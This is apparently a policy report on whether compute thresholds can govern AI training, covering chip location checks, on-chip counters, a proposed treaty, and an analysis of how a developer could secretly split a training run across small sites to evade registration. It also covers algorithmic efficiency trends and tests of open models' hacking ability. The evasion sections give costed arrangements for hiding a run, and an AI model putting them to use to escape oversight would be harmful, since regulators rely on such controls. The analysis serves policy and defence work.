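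Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. H100s already contain secure hardware that could hold the key. The system would fail if someone extracted the key from a chip and used it to answer from an ordinary computer in Singapore, or if the owner never connected the chip to the internet. In the second case, the government would at least know which chips to ask about. A location check would also have found nothing wrong in Malaysia, because the rented chips were where they were supposed to be.

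The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months. Neither chamber had passed it by early 2026. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers, which works for a suspicious shipment but not for millions of chips. In December Nvidia said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays, but that customers could choose whether to install it, which means smugglers will leave it off.

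Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep it optional, because a country that suspects Nvidia's chips of sending information to the US government has a reason to buy Huawei's instead. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or shutdown features, and the company publicly denied that its chips had any. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) also expected resistance from American companies and allies. They noted that Apple fought the FBI in court in 2016 over access to a terrorist's iPhone, and that France's AI commission saw the American order as a way to reinforce American dominance.

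### Checking what a data centre computes

Even a perfect registry would not show which chips were training a model. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by how ready they are, as he did in his survey of running models. Below are his ratings for the measures an inspector would want for identifying those chips.

| What the inspector wants to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site computing heavily? | Measure its electricity | Usable now |
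| Are the declared chips there? | Visit and count them | Usable now |
| Is it training a model or doing something else? | Compare power and network patterns with known examples | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| How much has each chip calculated? | A counter on the chip that its owner cannot alter | Needs research |
| Did the declared training run really take place as described? | Save copies of the weights along the way and repeat parts of the run | Needs research |
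| Have all parties to a treaty approved the run? | Chips that start only with every party's digital signature | Speculative |

The classifier in the third row has reached 95 percent accuracy at spotting AI training across ten kinds of model, but most of its alarms can still be false when training runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and that the classifier misjudges about 5 percent of training runs and 5 percent of other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. An inspector can check 60 alarms if the owner allows access. No one has systematically tested what happens when the owner disguises training as something else.

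Chips that count their own work would be more reliable. In one design that Ansari describes, an H100-sized chip carries 10,000 tiny security circuits of about 40,000 transistors each. Together these would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

of its transistors. Each circuit counts down an allowance and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out, unless an authority renews it. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters for finding faults and the owner can reach them through the chip's basic software. Nobody has made a working chip of the tamper-resistant kind. Ansari thinks that 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add defences against the tricks that thieves use on bank cards.

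Repeating parts of a run needs less new hardware. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals, runs the same data through the same network on a trusted machine, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. A developer who had secretly trained on other data, or for longer, would have trouble producing a consistent set of records. The inspector does not need to examine every chip either. If 5 percent of a site's chips took part in an undeclared run, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of

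1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent

But this only works for chips on the inspector's list, and researchers have yet to show that nobody can forge the records.

How strong these protections must be depends on the opponent. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly attack the software, and existing techniques can make that harder. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it, though doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore argues for making tampering detectable rather than impossible, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors cannot stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a fair chance of noticing.

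The best measures may also arrive late. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. A few governments could impose such designs while chip making remains concentrated, but he thinks this concentration could weaken by 2032, or by 2036 on a more hopeful view. These dates are guesses, but chips sold in 2026 will have none of these controls, and many will still be working in 2030.

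### A ban enforced through chips

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for two decades that very capable AI could kill everyone. Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Owners would have to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. As a last resort, members could destroy the hardware of a country that was secretly pushing ahead with AI development.

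The two limits fit together. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds

or about five years, to complete a forbidden run. Anyone who wanted to do it in 100 days would need 290 chips, and so would have to hide a cluster 18 times the size of the largest unregistered one. Compared with the European threshold, which a company can cross by sending a letter, this leaves much less to trust.

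Its thresholds are also very low. Training Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, would have been illegal. A single server with eight B300s, the kind that vLLM recommends for K3, amounts to nearly 20 H100-equivalents and would have to be registered. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies own such machines. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Inspectors could cover most of them by dealing with the five largest owners. The other 6 million or so would be spread among many owners in dozens of countries, and a few hundred missing chips would be enough for a violation.

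Scher and his colleagues also want to restrict research that would make training more efficient, because otherwise a fixed limit would protect less each year. That would mean policing what scientists publish, which in the United States would raise the same free-speech problems as requiring a licence for weights, but more severely.

Politics is the larger obstacle. Under the treaty, the two leading AI powers would have to give up most of what their companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build, and let foreigners monitor the remaining chips. Its supporters answer that both governments would sign if they came to believe the alternative was extinction, and that nuclear rivals have accepted inspections over lesser threats. But nuclear inspection took eleven years to set up. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposals in 1946 to the speech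 that began serious talks, three more to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another before it took effect. If talks on a compute treaty began in 2027 and took as long, inspectors would start work in 2038, two years after the later of Ansari's dates.

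## Can training be spread over many small sites to escape notice?

Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but a regulator who relies on them assumes that a big training run needs one. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that weaken this assumption by letting groups of chips in different places train one model while exchanging far less data than before.

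Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one developer coordinates the training of a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many participants contribute their own machines and no central body is in charge. An example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines on different continents, although it still decided who could take part.

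Large companies distribute their training mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a run that draws 10 gigawatts, several times more than any existing site. The data centres for such a run would be too large to hide, and one company could stop them all if a government ordered it to. Regulators face harder problems with a developer who secretly splits a run among sites too small to notice, and with an open network that has no operator they could order to stop.

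### Why ordinary training needs fast links

To train on many chips at once, a developer usually gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of each batch of text. Each group computes slightly different changes to the weights from its share. The groups have to average these changes before starting the next batch, so each group sends and receives a number for every weight in the model.

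Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One exchange, at 32 bits per number, would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

and the full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, or more than 5,000 years. Chips in a modern data centre exchange the same numbers over links that are thousands of times faster.

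### How DiLoCo works

Most attempts to get round this problem build on *DiLoCo* (2023), whose name stands for "distributed low-communication". The method repeats the following steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps. The original experiments tried between 50 and 2,000 and settled on 500.
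3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference sums up everything it learned in those steps.
4. The sites exchange these differences, usually in compressed form.
5. They average the differences, apply the average to the weights they all started from, and begin again with the result.

With 500 local steps, the sites exchange data 500 times less often. The averaging step also uses momentum, so the shared weights keep moving partly in the direction they took in earlier rounds.

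Compression saves about as much again. Covenant-72B, the largest model that anyone has trained this way over the public internet, is a good example. Its developers divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. They rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this shrinks the data by a factor of

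(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Covenant's sites exchanged data once every 30 steps. Together, the two methods reduce the data exchanged by a factor of about 4,400, which would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about 14 months.

Synchronizing less often makes the model slightly worse, because copies that train alone on different text diverge. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this on a small language model with two machines. Perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, rose from 34.1 with ordinary training to 35.4 with 128 local steps between synchronizations and 36.4 with 512.

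Training becomes less efficient as more copies of the model are added. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which up to eight copies did as well as ordinary training. However, Epoch AI uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one copy to eight wastes a third of the computation. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

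### What people have trained so far

Covenant-72B comes from a company called Covenant AI, working with researchers at Mila, a Canadian institute. Templar's *Checkpoint One* dates the start of training to 12 September 2025, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates the announcement of the finished model to 10 March 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens:

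6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about half of 10²⁴ and a twentieth of the European threshold.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run without permission. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and an average round used the work of about 17. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing.

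Lidin and colleagues say the participants used ordinary internet connections, with at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These speeds don't fit the other figures. A compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 145 seconds to upload at 110 megabits a second. Each site also had to download updates from up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes a second, or if they applied separately to each of a server's eight chips. In either case, the connections were much better than home broadband.

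On a widely used multiple-choice exam, Covenant scored 67.1 percent, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so Covenant had matched a model that was more than two and a half years old. Other networks have done much worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, scored 24.2 percent on the same exam, about what guessing would score on its four-option questions.

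| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 17 servers at a time, each with eight B200s or more |
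| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 48 A100s in five data centres |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |

Later projects have announced bigger models, but none seems to have used more computation. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the model the largest of its kind, but it is the largest only in number of parameters. His company stopped the run after two days to save money. At the speed it reached, about 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant was trained on.

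Each Covenant participant had to hold the entire model, which took a server that Cruz says costs about $50 an hour to rent. Orion instead cut its model into 16 slices and put each on a single chip costing $1.25 an hour. The slices have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout training, so the developers compressed those results by a factor of 64. *Agora* (2026) describes a similar design for Pluralis-8B, in which no participant held all the weights. Machines joined and left freely during the 40-day run, which was 63 percent as efficient as one on H100s in a data centre.

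Other claims have less evidence behind them. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports that a developer trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines, but does not mention how much text the model processed. Covenant's team left Bittensor, the blockchain network that Covenant ran on, in the spring of 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz, the part of the network they left behind then planned a trillion-parameter training run. It has since published two smaller models. One is Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which came out of an open competition. The other is a 110-billion-parameter starting point that, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, still consists of random numbers.

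Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would match frontier runs in size after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips to keep growing at that rate, and does not expect them to catch up this decade.

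### A developer with something to hide

A rich developer could buy the chips that volunteer projects have to attract. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks whether such a developer could train a large model in secret. MIRI's proposed treaty would make owners register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman's hypothetical developer keeps every site below that limit, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second and trains for up to 740 days.

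Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, which satellite images would not reveal. Covenant's participants would have been slightly over that limit, since eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by Rahman's ratings.

Rahman multiplies several factors to estimate how much useful training survives the splitting:

- Local steps. Longer gaps between exchanges let the copies drift further apart. A model with 250 billion parameters keeps about 91 percent of its efficiency with 50 local steps.
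- Compression. Rahman assumes that 150-fold compression keeps 99 percent, based on Covenant's results.
- Number of copies. Two copies can each find a good solution whose average is a bad one. This is usually the largest loss, and leaves between 90 and 15 percent. Large models suffer less from it than small ones.
- Slicing. If a model is too big for one site, several sites share a copy, and compressing the results that pass between them costs some accuracy.

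For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman's cheapest arrangement is 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200 chips each. A site's rated speed is 31.68 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, and 740 days is about 63.9 million seconds. The factors above multiply to 0.37. If the chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed, which is normal for a large run, the total is

34 × 31.68 × 10¹⁵ × 63.9 million × 0.40 × 0.37 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

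as Rahman finds. He calls this "local-equivalent" compute, meaning the amount of training in a single data centre that would be equally useful. A further adjustment covers models that are too small for the amount of text they learn from, a common problem when each site has limited memory. The last column below shows what the same sites would achieve in six months instead of 740 days.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Local-equivalent FLOP | Adjusted for model size | Local-equivalent after six months |
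|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
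| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

### How far to trust the numbers

The result for 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, is the best supported. A training run of that size takes 32 chips at two sites, and Covenant has already done half that much computation with about 17 servers working together. The treaty's limit on unregistered clusters was meant to make such a run take five years. By Rahman's method, roughly ten sites costing about $9 million could finish it in six months.

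The estimate is much less certain at 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman fitted his factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, whereas the largest entry in the table has 2,353 copies of a model with 180 billion parameters. He acknowledges that the exact values are very uncertain at this scale, but considers it a robust finding that split training can cross the thresholds.

The figures in the two largest entries are also correct only if the chips run at about 2.7 percent of their rated speed, not 40 percent. In both entries, each copy of the model is split between two sites, so the chips presumably spend most of their time waiting for results to arrive over a slow connection. Most of the $3.8 billion therefore pays for idle time on about 75,000 H100s. Faster connections could make the run much cheaper. Orion's chips averaged 31 percent of their rated speed with connections of around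 a gigabit a second, even though the model was split into 16 slices.

Money would not solve the problem of data. For the 10²⁶ run, the evader needs

10²⁶ ÷ (0.393 × 6 × 180 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens

or more than six times as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. Rahman writes of tens of trillions, and concedes that even this is more than developers have managed to collect from the open web. The evader would have to repeat the same text many times, which teaches a model less each time. Even with unlimited text, the finished model would be worth only 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-planned training, less than Meta spent on its largest Llama in 2024. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh on models that are moderately too small, because developers often choose a small model to save money when running it. But this one would train on 51 times the ideal amount of text, which is hardly moderate.

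A developer could plausibly find the roughly 28 trillion tokens that the 10²⁵ run needs, but the run's length is a weakness. In six months, the sites would do only about a quarter of the work, and the arrangements for 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would each fall well short of their own targets. This is true even if one counts every operation the chips perform, as the European threshold does, without deducting for inefficiency. Rahman writes that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins", which holds for the five larger arrangements if the relevant threshold is always the treaty's 10²⁴. Among the arrangements in the table, only the two that cost billions would reach a local-equivalent 10²⁵ in six months, though one designed for a shorter run might be cheaper.

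The 740 days also depend on the treaty. A training run is too long if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods, would finish first. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible run at the current rate of progress is four and a half months. He reaches two years by assuming that a treaty has slowed progress in chips and software by more than three-quarters.

Rahman's claim that $31 million of hardware would be enough to violate the EU's AI Act, or $3.8 billion to violate California's law, is therefore misleading, because neither law requires anyone to register a cluster. A developer willing to lie to the European Commission could train in an ordinary data centre for less money and in less time. The figures are better read as the price of evading a future system that has the same thresholds and also inspects every large site.

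### Finding a hidden network

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures:

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
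| Limit on a site's memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to expose the training, because a site in the 10²⁵ run could operate on less than 40 megabits a second. The average American connection can upload or download at that speed, and encryption would hide the content. Rahman adds that an evader could route the traffic through intermediate servers to make the sites harder to trace.

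But those servers may be a weakness. In Covenant's design, every site downloads every other site's update. With 34 copies of a 160-billion-parameter model, each site would have to download about 145 gigabytes a round, which would take more than three hours at 100 megabits a second. An evader with connections that slow would do better to have one server average the updates and send each site the result. That server would communicate with every site, so investigators who found it could identify them all.

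A chip registry is Rahman's strongest technical measure, since split training wastes computation and so needs more chips. Its effectiveness depends on how small a number of missing chips it can detect. The 10²⁵ run uses 544 chips, while the middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000. The 75,000 chips for the 10²⁶ run would be much harder to overlook. An evader could also combine older, untracked chips of different types. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained a small model on two generations of the company's chips. The slowest groups were 18 percent behind the fastest, but the model performed as well as one trained with every group waiting for the others.

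The limit on memory is meant to close a loophole in the treaty. Fifty older A100 chips calculate about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory, so they can hold a much larger model without exceeding a limit on speed alone. Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that an evader would then need five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that the 10²⁵ run would cost about 50% more. MIRI's earlier post, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), estimated that the cost would nearly double.

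Both estimates depend on slow connections between sites. With gigabit lines, Rahman's cheapest 10²⁵ run uses 16 sites with 16 H100s each and costs $13 million. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new limit would not affect the run, and the model would be almost as good as the one from 34 sites. Rahman notes that a fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the chips at each site. Better ways of dividing models could weaken the limit further. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, trained parts of a network separately, each with its own goal, so that no machine needed enough memory to train the whole model. So far they have shown this only for a very small model, and in their simulations quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of updates arrived in time.

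The evader may not have to own any chips, because it could split the run among cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the way criminals divide cash into deposits too small for a bank to report. At $2 an hour per chip, 16 H100s cost

16 × $2 × 24 × 740 ≈ $570,000

over the full 740 days. A cloud company that looks only at customers who spend millions would ignore this one. Ansari notes that software for recognising training becomes less accurate when several providers share a run. The timing of the exchanges might give it away, but INTELLECT-1's sites trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, and an evader could vary the interval. Providers would have to compare their customer records to see the pattern, and no law makes them do so.

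People may be easier to find than data traffic. Someone has to buy, install and repair the machines at every site, and any of them could report the project. Rahman models whistleblower rewards on those of the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, to offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. MIRI's post calls it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such a network secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. This is persuasive for the 10²⁶ run, though Rahman's later figure is 4,706 sites. But a handful of loyal employees could maintain 34 sites, or 16, and whistleblower rewards would help little if the employer were a foreign government.

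Investigators could also track spending. Rahman thinks that authorities in a market economy would easily notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. But in the Super Micro case, authorities did not bring charges until many of the servers had allegedly gone to China, and the hardware for the 10²⁵ run would cost about an eightieth as much as the servers in that case.

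There is a precedent for letting a rival's inspectors in at short notice. Under a treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each allowed 18 inspections a year of their nuclear forces. Inspectors who find one training site may discover the others from its network records. But with the newest methods, training continues when some sites drop out, and the operators would have time to hide the rest. Inspectors would need to visit all the suspected sites at once, much as police did when they seized Emotet's servers.

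All this makes a secret training run at 10²⁶ FLOP risky for anyone but a state. A run at 10²⁴ or even 10²⁵ FLOP might be small enough for a careful company to hide, especially before most chips have location checks.

### Networks that train in the open

Covenant's developers worked openly, coordinating the training through a public blockchain and publishing the weights while it was still going on. A regulator could easily have found the run, but might not have known whom to order to stop it. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network in which participants deal directly with one another could train or run a model "with no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

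As of 2025 they knew of no network that had got that far, and Covenant did not get that far either. Its participants exchanged updates through storage they rented from Cloudflare, an American company. In each round, a program called a validator tested samples of the updates to determine whose work counted. Covenant AI also chose the design and the training text. An order to Cloudflare or Covenant AI would probably have halted the run, at least for a while. A later network could do without rented storage, much as Napster's successors did without a central index.

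Governments can also put pressure on a training network through its payments. Bittensor rewards participants with a digital currency, which has value only if people can sell it. According to BlockEden.xyz, the network's backers timed their trillion-parameter plan to coincide with an American regulator's review of a fund that would invest in the currency. Backers who want the fund approved have a reason to obey the regulator.

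Volunteers would be harder to influence, but they have weaker machines. Pluralis-8B, which relied mostly on consumer chips, used almost 400 times less computation than the European threshold. The best evidence that volunteers could do more is Folding@home, a medical research project to which volunteers contributed about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the same computing power could complete 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's calculations were very different from AI training, so a real training network of that size would achieve less.

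A government might also decide to leave such networks alone. Kryś and colleagues point out that the networks could reduce the power of a few large companies and let hospitals or car owners contribute to a model without sharing their private data. If the resulting models remain much less capable than the most advanced ones, the government may have little reason to intervene.

If a government did intervene, whether training could continue would depend on who held the weights. If it had stopped Covenant halfway, anyone with the latest published copy and enough chips could have resumed the training. Each participant in Pluralis-8B held only one part of the model during training, so shutting down everyone who held a particular part would have left the others with an incomplete model.

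## Does the computing needed fall too fast for rules based on it?

Splitting a training run makes it easier to hide, and so does reducing the computation it needs. Developers reduce it every year by finding better network designs, ways of adjusting the weights and training text. Researchers call this progress in algorithmic efficiency, and usually express it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given ability falls in a year. If the factor is 3, an ability that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in two. The factor excludes improvements in chips, which make each FLOP cheaper without changing how many a model needs.

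A compute threshold is a fixed number, so a regulator needs to know how quickly it goes out of date.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar yearly factors of about 4 from Dario Amodei and about 3 from research on the prices of open models. In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

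MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also from December 2025, covers only abilities that an earlier model had reached. Its author grouped models by test score and measured how quickly the training compute needed for each score fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and another way of averaging gives the 60 in the title. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

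Suppose a developer first reaches some ability with 10²⁶ FLOP. At a factor of 3, the time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough is

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and the other estimates give shorter times:

| Yearly factor | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If the computing needed fell a hundredfold, a 100-day training run that took 29,000 H100s would take 290. That is the difference between a building with its own electrical substation and 37 servers. Ho's range for the yearly reduction runs from a factor of 1, which means no reduction at all, to a factor of 50, which would produce a hundredfold drop in 14 months.

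The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 figure measures text prediction and leaves out most of what post-training and reasoning have added since. MIRI's figure includes those gains because it uses scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A reader of the full post thought this made the figure too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks and some of the questions leak into training text. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so part of their score comes from inference compute, which the training figure doesn't count.

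The data are thin as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold. A few models from Epoch AI's own database, which gives each one a combined score from many benchmarks, show how much depends on the choice of examples:

- OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, used less than a sixth as much and scores higher. That implies a factor of at least 2.8 a year.
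- Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh of the compute and scores almost the same, 148 against 150. That implies a factor of about 170, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.
- In July 2025 xAI and Alibaba released models with similar scores within about two weeks of each other. By Epoch AI's estimate, which is again speculative, xAI's Grok 4 had taken a hundred times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

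A trend that starts from a wasteful model such as Grok 4 will look very steep. But a regulator worried about other developers catching up needs the catch-up rate, which is probably above a factor of 3 a year. A factor between 3 and 16 seems the most reasonable guess. The computing needed would then fall a hundredfold in 20 months to a little over four years.

The European threshold has already started to miss capable models. Moonshot trained K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and K2.5 nearly matched a model trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵. To keep covering models of the same ability, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to a third or less of its previous level every year, and each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rule. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, the rule will still apply to the developers who use the most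 compute, and they are at least the most likely to build something new.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between open-weight models and the best models is a more direct measure of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest combined score and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to 2025.

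The test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. Requiring it to have the higher score outright lengthens the gap to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Companies also sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so the true frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

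The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its estimate of four to seven months on hacking alone. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the gap had been six to ten months in most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. With five attempts at each, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

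AISI trusts the second result less because it has only a few such networks to test on. Nobody defends these networks either, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's. However, AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. Two other measurements of hacking ability agree fairly well. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study found a lag of 5.7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

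A model only a few months behind the best can still be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking despite its high general rank. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers also gave K3 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best models could use 20 of these flaws on average to run any program on the victim's machine, which is the worst an attacker can do with them, while K3 could not do this with any. K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes carry out an attack on a small, badly defended company by itself once someone has given it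 access to the network.

### Why the followers stay close

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Does that fit a lag of a few months? Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. With an efficiency factor of 3, each year's best run is worth 15 of the last year's, and the follower is behind by

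log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 years

or ten months. With a factor of 16 the lag is six months. In this simple model faster progress shortens the lag but never removes it, because the leader benefits from every new method too.

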